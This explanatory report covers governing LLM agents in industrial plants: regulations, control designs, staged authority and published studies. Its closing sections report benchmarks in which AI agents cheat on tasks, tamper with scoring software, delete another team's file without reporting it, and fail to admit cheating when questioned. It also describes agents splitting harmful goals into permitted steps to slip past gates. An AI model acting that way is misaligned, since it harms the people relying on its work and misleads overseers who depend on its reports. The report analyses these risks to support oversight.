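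Under the regulation, machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy must not act beyond their defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct these machines at all times so that the machines stay safe. Changes to a control system's settings or rules are forbidden if they could create a hazard, including during a learning phase. Manufacturers must enable software-based safety systems to record their safety-related decisions, and the records must be kept for one year. They must also enable a log of safety software versions that covers five years.

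A plant can also take on a manufacturer's duties. If it adds an agent that the machine's maker did not plan for, and the addition creates a new hazard that needs extra protective measures, the law may treat it as a substantial modification. The plant would then have to show that the modified machine is safe.

The Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. AI Law Wiki attributes the change to lobbying by Germany and companies including Siemens and ASML. Supporters argued that manufacturers shouldn't have to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules.

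Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation that the change leaves workers without AI-specific protection for up to two years. Manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee. The Machinery Regulation has rules on self-evolving systems, so Ståhl and Romani go too far when they say it has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. They are right that it lacks much of the AI Act's detail, for example on data governance. EUROGIP points out that the regulation's essential safety requirements still apply during the transition, and that the stated aim is to reorganise the AI duties without abolishing them.

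The AI Act rules that the Commission must carry over include those on logging and oversight by design, but not Article 26, which sets the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI. A machine's manufacturer would therefore have to make human oversight possible, but the employer's duty to provide a competent overseer would depend on ordinary workplace safety law.

### Which properties no rule clearly demands

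The table shows the closest requirement for each of the six properties. Many of the binding rules cover only high-risk AI, machinery or hazardous chemical plants.

| Property | Closest binding rule | Closest standard or voluntary guidance | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | AI Act: rules on the data used to develop high-risk AI | CISA and ASD's ACSC: a list of software components from the vendor | The origin of the evidence and authority behind each proposed change |
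| Constraints | Machinery Regulation: no changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard | IEC 61511: independent safety functions | A check of every proposal outside the model |
| Consensus | None for industrial control | ISA/IEC 62443: dual approval at security level 4 | Any requirement for several AI checkers |
| Human review | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | CISA and ASD's ACSC: limited active control without a person | Tests of how well reviewers perform |
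| Bounded actuation | Machinery Regulation: a defined task and movement space | CISA: write permissions for each data point | Limits on the size, speed and accumulation of changes |
| Auditability | AI Act and Machinery Regulation: logs | CISA and ASD's ACSC: a separate AI identity in logs | Evidence that an outsider can reconstruct a decision |

Consensus has the least support. The AI Act requires two people to confirm some results separately, but only when AI identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Language models often share errors, so the lack of a rule requiring several AI checkers may not matter much.

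The gap in provenance is more serious because a plant could meet the rules on development data and software components and still let an agent act on an anonymous note. The lack of cumulative limits also matters because small permitted steps can add up to a large change.

### What older rules already forbid

Some older rules restrict agents more than the AI laws do. OSHA's process safety rule requires a written procedure for managing changes to technology, equipment and operating procedures at the plants it covers. An agent that installed new control logic without following that procedure would put the employer in breach, even if the logic worked correctly. The rule exempts replacements in kind, such as swapping a pump for one that meets the same specification. A new version of a language model would be hard to fit into that exemption because it may behave differently from the old one.

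OSHA's maintenance rules are even stricter. Before a technician works on hazardous equipment, someone must physically isolate it from its energy sources, usually with a lock. A control circuit doesn't count as isolation, so an agent can't make a pipe safe to open just by commanding a valve to close. Normally, only the worker who applied the lock may remove it.

Binding reliability standards for the North American power grid require certified human operators in real-time control positions. An agent can advise those operators, and the standards don't rule out automation, but a grid company can't leave one of those positions to an agent alone.

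## How the controls restrict and extend the autonomy of LLM agents

A grid company that must keep a certified operator in a control position can still let an agent diagnose faults, search manuals and draft a switching plan. The staffing rule removes only one part of the agent's autonomy, and the six controls likewise restrict some parts more than others.

### The parts of autonomy

| Part | Example at the tank | Main restriction | What the restriction costs |
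|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | Trying to save steam when the engineer asked for warm contents | Provenance: the goal must trace back to a person with authority | The agent can't pursue an improvement that nobody requested |
| Planning | Checking the steam supply before asking for more heat | Constraints, which can reject individual steps | Little, unless engineers also fix the order of the steps |
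| Choosing tools | Querying the historian or requesting a setpoint change | Permissions and the list of permitted settings | The agent can't use equipment that nobody listed |
| Acting without approval | Raising the setpoint to 84 °C | Human review and consensus | Delay |
| Changing its own limits | Raising its maximum from 86 to 90 °C | Bounded actuation, with limits that only people can widen | A limit that is too tight stays in place until somebody reviews it |

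Auditability isn't in the table because a log doesn't stop an agent from doing anything. It gives people evidence for granting or withdrawing authority.

An agent can have a lot of one kind of autonomy and none of another, so a single scale from "manual" to "autonomous" can't fully describe it. For example, an agent that devises its own ten-step diagnosis but can't write to a controller has more freedom to plan than a script that opens a valve every night, but less power over the plant.

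### What industrial agents do now

Most industrial agents in published research assist people. In *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) reviewed systems built on foundation models, a class of AI models that includes LLMs. In September 2025 they searched four databases for work published since 2020 and found 2,341 unique records. An LLM scored the titles and abstracts for relevance, and the researchers checked some of the low-scoring records. They read the remaining papers in full and kept 88, each describing an application or case study in which the model helped make decisions.

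Of the 88 systems, 66 (75.0%) were laboratory prototypes or early demonstrations, and eight (9.1%) were at or near deployment. Assisting users was a purpose of 71 systems, and control was a purpose of 23. Companies may keep working systems confidential, so the share in operation could be higher. The search also predates the models released in 2026.

Henkel and colleagues compared these systems with an earlier review of 145 publications, most of which predate the use of foundation models in industrial agents:

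| Capability | Share of systems in the earlier review | Share of the 88 newer systems |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting with people | 29% | 66% |
| Dealing with uncertainty | 7% | 42% |
| Adapting to change | 32% | 56% |
| Negotiating with other agents | 42% | 3% |

The figures count papers that report a capability and don't measure how well the system performs. The two reviews also selected their papers differently, so language models may not explain all of the change.

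Older agents often represented machines or orders that bargained over a production schedule under fixed protocols. The newer systems usually have few agents, which mostly help people, so there is less to negotiate. The LLM agents that Poudel and colleagues tested bargained over generators and batteries with some success, so the 3% doesn't mean that such agents can't negotiate. But Henkel and colleagues consider conventional algorithms better for well-defined calculations such as scheduling, and think the strength of language models is interpreting context and reasoning under uncertainty.

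The limitation mentioned most often in the 88 papers was doubt about whether results would hold outside the test setting. Unstable or invented output and a lack of good data tied for second, followed by computing cost and slow responses.

### When a fault is not on the list

A conventional production program needs an instruction for every fault it should recover from. Engineers can't write one for every silent fault, where a machine reports success but has done nothing. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* tested whether agents could recover from such faults in a simulated factory, where stations around a hexagonal conveyor assemble wooden blocks on plates.

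The study compared three designs. In the orchestrator design, one agent runs the conveyor and gives tasks to an agent at each station. In the peer-to-peer design, the station agents message one another directly. In the monolithic design, a single agent controls everything. All three used Gemma 4 31B and attempted nine production tasks ten times each.

Every design completed the five simplest tasks in every run, and succeeded in at least 90% of runs with two orders at once. The remaining three tasks involved hidden faults:

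| Hidden fault | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Monolithic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every block at one station is defective | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| A station reports inserting blocks but inserts none | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| A conveyor section reports moving plates but doesn't | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Average over all nine tasks | 87% | 93% | 93% |

The orchestrator's view of the whole conveyor helped it find a way around the broken section. But with the defective blocks, it usually kept sending plates back and forth between assembly and inspection until it ran out of time, after about 17 minutes on average. An agent with this much freedom to plan needs limits on its time and number of attempts.

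The agents got around the broken section by using the ordinary command for moving plates to send the plate in the other direction, so they needed no new kind of action. Software also hid any tool that made no physical sense at the time, such as inspection when no plate was in the inspection station. A fixed list of actions can therefore leave room for useful planning. Requiring engineers to list every permitted sequence would remove much more of the agents' value. But a wrong sequence in this factory only wastes time, whereas in a chemical plant a harmful combination of permitted steps could empty a drum.

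Requiring repeatable outputs also restricts agents, though perhaps only slightly. The factory researchers left some randomness in the model so that agents could try different recovery strategies in different runs, but they didn't test the agents without it. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), the agents ran without deliberate randomness and could still revise a rejected plan, because each rejection gave the model new information.

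The factory study also suggests having an agent write a production program in simulation and an engineer approve the program before it runs on real equipment. The program would then behave predictably, but it might not recover from a fault that never came up in the simulation.

Xia (2026) writes in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a University of Stuttgart dissertation, that the flexibility of LLM agents is useful for work with too many combinations of tasks and conditions to list. For simple, repetitive tasks, a conventional PLC program is more efficient and reliable.

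Xia's results also show that unusual cases can be harder for agents than standard ones. In 100 test cases based on a modular production system, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, chose the correct command in all standard situations but only 41% of exceptions. After further training on examples from the system, it reached 100% in both. Three smaller or open-weight models also reached at least 91% on exceptions after training, but a fourth fell from 19% to 9%. Such training needs representative examples, which are hardest to collect for the rare situations where an agent would be most useful.

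All of these systems ran in laboratories or simulations, or processed documents. People monitored the production experiments throughout, and Xia says the results don't imply that the agents are completely reliable. The agents also relied on accurate digital descriptions of the equipment, which many older plants lack. Xia concludes such agents are best used as assistants, with people supervising them and making the final decisions.

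### Four views of where control belongs

Designers disagree about how much of this freedom to leave to the model:

| View | What the LLM may decide | What has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic gate | What to plan and propose | Fixed checks on every proposed change |
| Institutional attestation | How to plan, and whether to take actions not designated as high-risk | Fixed checks on high-risk actions, using independent evidence |
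| Neurocognitive governance | Whether its own action complies with the rules | The model, which can refer cases to a person |
| Fixed decision points | Which option to choose at set points in a process | The process that engineers wrote, and a person for some choices |

The main argument for a deterministic gate is that its limits hold even if the model is wrong or controlled by an attacker. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, object that such gates typically check each request without taking earlier ones into account. In their example, an agent makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination. Each looks normal, but together they suggest an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold.

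Marín and Chaudhary propose allowing an action only if S ≥ B + ε. S is an estimate of the agent's ability to act correctly, based on what the system can observe. B is an estimate of the risk the system can't observe directly, and ε is a safety margin. B includes signs that the agent's behaviour has drifted and that a series of actions is riskier than each one alone. They provide software and worked examples but no empirical test.

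Their objection is weaker against a gate that tracks cumulative change as well as applying fixed rules. Joo and Kim's gate does both, so it can stop a series of small steps. It can't detect a harmful pattern that nobody described in advance. That is a good reason to add a drift monitor, but not to let the monitor overrule a hard limit.

The institutional attestation model in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* comes from professions such as medicine. A prescription for a controlled drug requires a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each confirmed by a different source, but nobody monitors the doctor's reasoning. Under the model, an AI agent would declare the action it wants to take and receive a random reference number and a list of required evidence. It would then collect signed statements from independent systems, each with that number and an expiry time. A central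 hub would check the statements against a fixed policy and either carry out the action or issue a narrow permission.

For the tank, the maintenance system might confirm that the relief valve works, and a laboratory system might confirm that the contents are stable at 84 °C. Engineers could add another requirement without changing the agent, because it reads the list of requirements each time. However, the controls depend on people designating the right actions as high-risk, and the paper acknowledges that an agent could split a harmful goal into steps that each have valid evidence. This is a serious problem in a process plant, where lowering a level setpoint may be routine one day and dangerous during a leak the next. A plant using this model should treat every write to a controller as high-risk and leave only reading, simulating and drafting ungoverned.

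*Think Before You Act* describes a neurocognitive model in which the agent reads the relevant rules before each important action, then decides whether to proceed, revise its plan or refer the decision to a person. The rules come in four layers: for all agents, for one workflow, for one agent and for temporary situations such as an emergency. The paper argues that people follow rules more reliably when they understand them than when others merely enforce them, and that the same should hold for agents.

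The agent made the correct decision in 38 of 40 runs in a retail supply chain, with a delay of 0.65 seconds per action. With so few runs, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. The paper emphasises that the agent never referred a case to a person unnecessarily, but the agent missed one of the 20 cases it should have referred, a $45,000 order. A written rule required human approval for orders above $10,000, and one line of ordinary code could have enforced it. The agent had found the right rules but drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

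The evidence that the agent can handle unforeseen cases is also weak, because the agent that refused to contact an unverified supplier already had a rule restricting it to verified ones. The paper concedes that applications needing certainty should add a deterministic layer, and it doesn't test the model systematically against prompt injection.

In the fourth view, the LLM acts only at decision points inside a process that engineers have fixed in advance. Ao, Fang and Xu (2026) describe such a system in *RecSys Factory*. The system helps staff at Tencent, the Chinese technology company where the three work, maintain the software that recommends products to customers. The LLM interprets a request such as "re-run yesterday's training" and selects one of 29 documented procedures, which then runs as written. If a training job fails, the LLM reads the error logs and suggests new settings, which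 a person can approve, reject or replace. If the model's confidence is below 0.4, the system disables the approve button and the person has to write the new settings.

The design lets the LLM interpret requests and error messages while keeping the process predictable. Over 78 days, the platform ran 1,624 tool commands from two developers' accounts, of which 78.6% succeeded. Some of the rest were correct reports that data wasn't ready. Ao and colleagues recall that the time needed to set up the system for a new business line fell from about 14 days to three, but they had no controlled baseline. The approval process has had only a 16-run pilot with test users. The confidence threshold is a weak safeguard if the model is confidently wrong.

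Making the agents predictable takes a lot of engineering work. Ao and colleagues estimate that a new business line needs three to six person-months, plus 40 to 80 hours of review a month. Some of the benefits come from ordinary software. In one business line, for example, a preset check of nine data sources found three faults that could have silently corrupted the training data.

These views are partly compatible, because an agent can reason about the rules before making a request, and a gate can then check that request. The harder choice is whether to fix the order of steps in advance. A system like RecSys Factory would have routed around the broken conveyor only if someone had written a procedure for it. For a reactor, a fixed order may be worth the lost flexibility, because an untested sequence could be more dangerous than the fault.

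### Do controls lead people to delegate more?

Supporters of strict controls often argue that operators will delegate more to an agent if its mistakes can't do much damage. The argument is sound, though limited. Suppose each of an agent's setpoint changes saves $50 of steam, but 1% of them are bad. If a bad change costs $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000 per change, which far exceeds the saving, so the task shouldn't be delegated. If limits on the agent reduce the cost of a bad change to $2,000, the expected loss falls to $20 and delegation pays, even though the model makes bad changes just as often.

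The result depends on how reliable the limits are. If they fail for one bad change in 20, and each failure costs $100,000, the expected loss rises to $69 per change and delegation no longer pays. More delegation also means more mistakes in total. An agent that makes 5,000 changes a year with a 1% error rate will make 50 bad ones. A plant can use this calculation for lost production and worn equipment, but it shouldn't use it to trade steam savings against injuries.

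Experiments support the narrower claim that checks can make an agent more useful. Vyas and Mercangöz gave language models 180 randomly generated maps of a system's possible states and asked them for a route from a fault to normal operation. Software rejected impossible steps and explained why. With up to five corrections, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route every time. In a second test, a language model controlled two heaters on a laboratory device about as well as a conventional controller, and the correction loop was critical. If the agent runs out of attempts, control passes to a cautious fallback or a person.

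These tests measured the agents' success, not how much authority operators were willing to give them. Joo and Kim came closer to measuring that authority in their live runs, where they let agents change real setpoints behind a gate, but they were testing the agents, not running a production plant.

Badly designed controls can also remove autonomy without making the plant safer, as when Rosenthal's gate rejected the required product specification. An operator who sees many such rejections may stop using the agent or, worse, weaken the gate.

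### Expanding authority in stages

Honeywell, which sells industrial automation, has published criteria for which tasks agents may do alone, based on ambiguity rather than technical difficulty. According to TeckNexus' *Where Industrial AI Agents Should Be Allowed to Act Alone*, the company favours repeatable tasks with a clear correct outcome, such as handling sensor faults, updating logbooks and optimising a process within known limits. Honeywell leaves ambiguous, new, safety-critical or regulatory decisions to people. These criteria are a vendor's opinion, not evidence that the tasks are safe to delegate.

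The list also includes routine startup and shutdown. These follow written procedures, but they take the plant through unusual conditions. The decision to let an agent act alone should therefore depend on how quickly a mistake could cause harm and whether anyone could reverse it, as well as on how clear the procedure is.

Ao and colleagues report that their company expanded and withdrew a model's automated authority according to its results. This was a conventional machine-learning model that ranked offers for phone customers, not the LLM. For one carrier, the model increased revenue per thousand views by 10–31% in four of seven regional groups and made almost no difference in the other three. For a second carrier, analysis identified nine groups in which the model was likely to reduce revenue, and the operator returned them to fixed rules. Ao and colleagues expected this to raise revenue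 in those groups by 14–45%, but they don't report a measured gain.

The useful feature of this case is that the operator withdrew authority from nine groups without switching off the whole system. A plant could similarly let an agent adjust a chiller in normal operation but not during startup. The table shows one possible sequence of levels:

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next level | Reason to move back |
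|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advise | Read data and diagnose faults | Correct diagnoses on past and simulated faults | Repeated false or missed diagnoses |
| 2. Propose | Request changes that a person must approve | 300 proposals in a row that independent reviewers judge acceptable | An unsafe proposal |
| 3. Act within narrow limits | Make small, reversible changes without approval | Results as good as the operators', with no unexplained changes | A change outside the gate, or an unreliable sensor |
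| 4. Act within wider limits | Change more settings or take larger steps | Not applicable | Any of the above, or a new model version |

The 300 acceptable proposals would suggest an error rate below about 1%, if future conditions resemble those in the trial. An agent that makes two proposals a day would need five months to reach that number. Rare faults might not occur in that time, so engineers would have to add simulated ones. Routine approvals by a busy operator shouldn't count towards the 300.

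Marín and Chaudhary propose letting software automatically reduce an agent's authority but never increase it, a rule similar to ADMITBench's. Repeated false alarms could then gradually remove all of the agent's authority, so people need a regular procedure for restoring it.

### Do more capable models need fewer controls?

A more capable model may make fewer mistakes about how a plant works, but it won't necessarily obey the plant's rules. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring software and crossing boundaries (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without filing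 a report.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Given the gap between the two Google models, a buyer can infer little about how a particular model will behave from its supplier's name. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Plants that keep their data on site often need open-weight models, so they may have to rely more on controls outside the model.

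Even the lowest rate of rule-breaking, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% of requests, would be too high for an agent without a gate. In a plant with 40 requests an hour, the agent would break rules about eight times a day. The true rate in a plant could be much lower or higher, because Gray Swan didn't test industrial control.

An earlier study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits, and every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, published by The Next Web, reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, over 475 runs per model. The rate did not fall steadily across the three OpenAI versions. Gray Swan's lower figure for GPT-6.2 Astra may reflect better training, but the two tests differ too much to compare directly.

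*Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, published by The Decoder, reports that the institute attributes much of the variation in cheating to how developers train their models, including training meant to make them behave well. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were not more likely to cheat, but future models could cheat more effectively. A better model could therefore break rules less often and still be harder to catch.

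Operators can't rely on an agent to report what it did. When AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently admit to the attempts, and they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

A plant can reasonably drop some controls as models improve. A model that always submits valid requests no longer needs repeated reminders about the format, and one with a long record of good diagnoses may need fewer reviews of low-risk advice. The single write path, hard limits and independent log should stay, because they also protect against bad sensors, stolen credentials and planted instructions.
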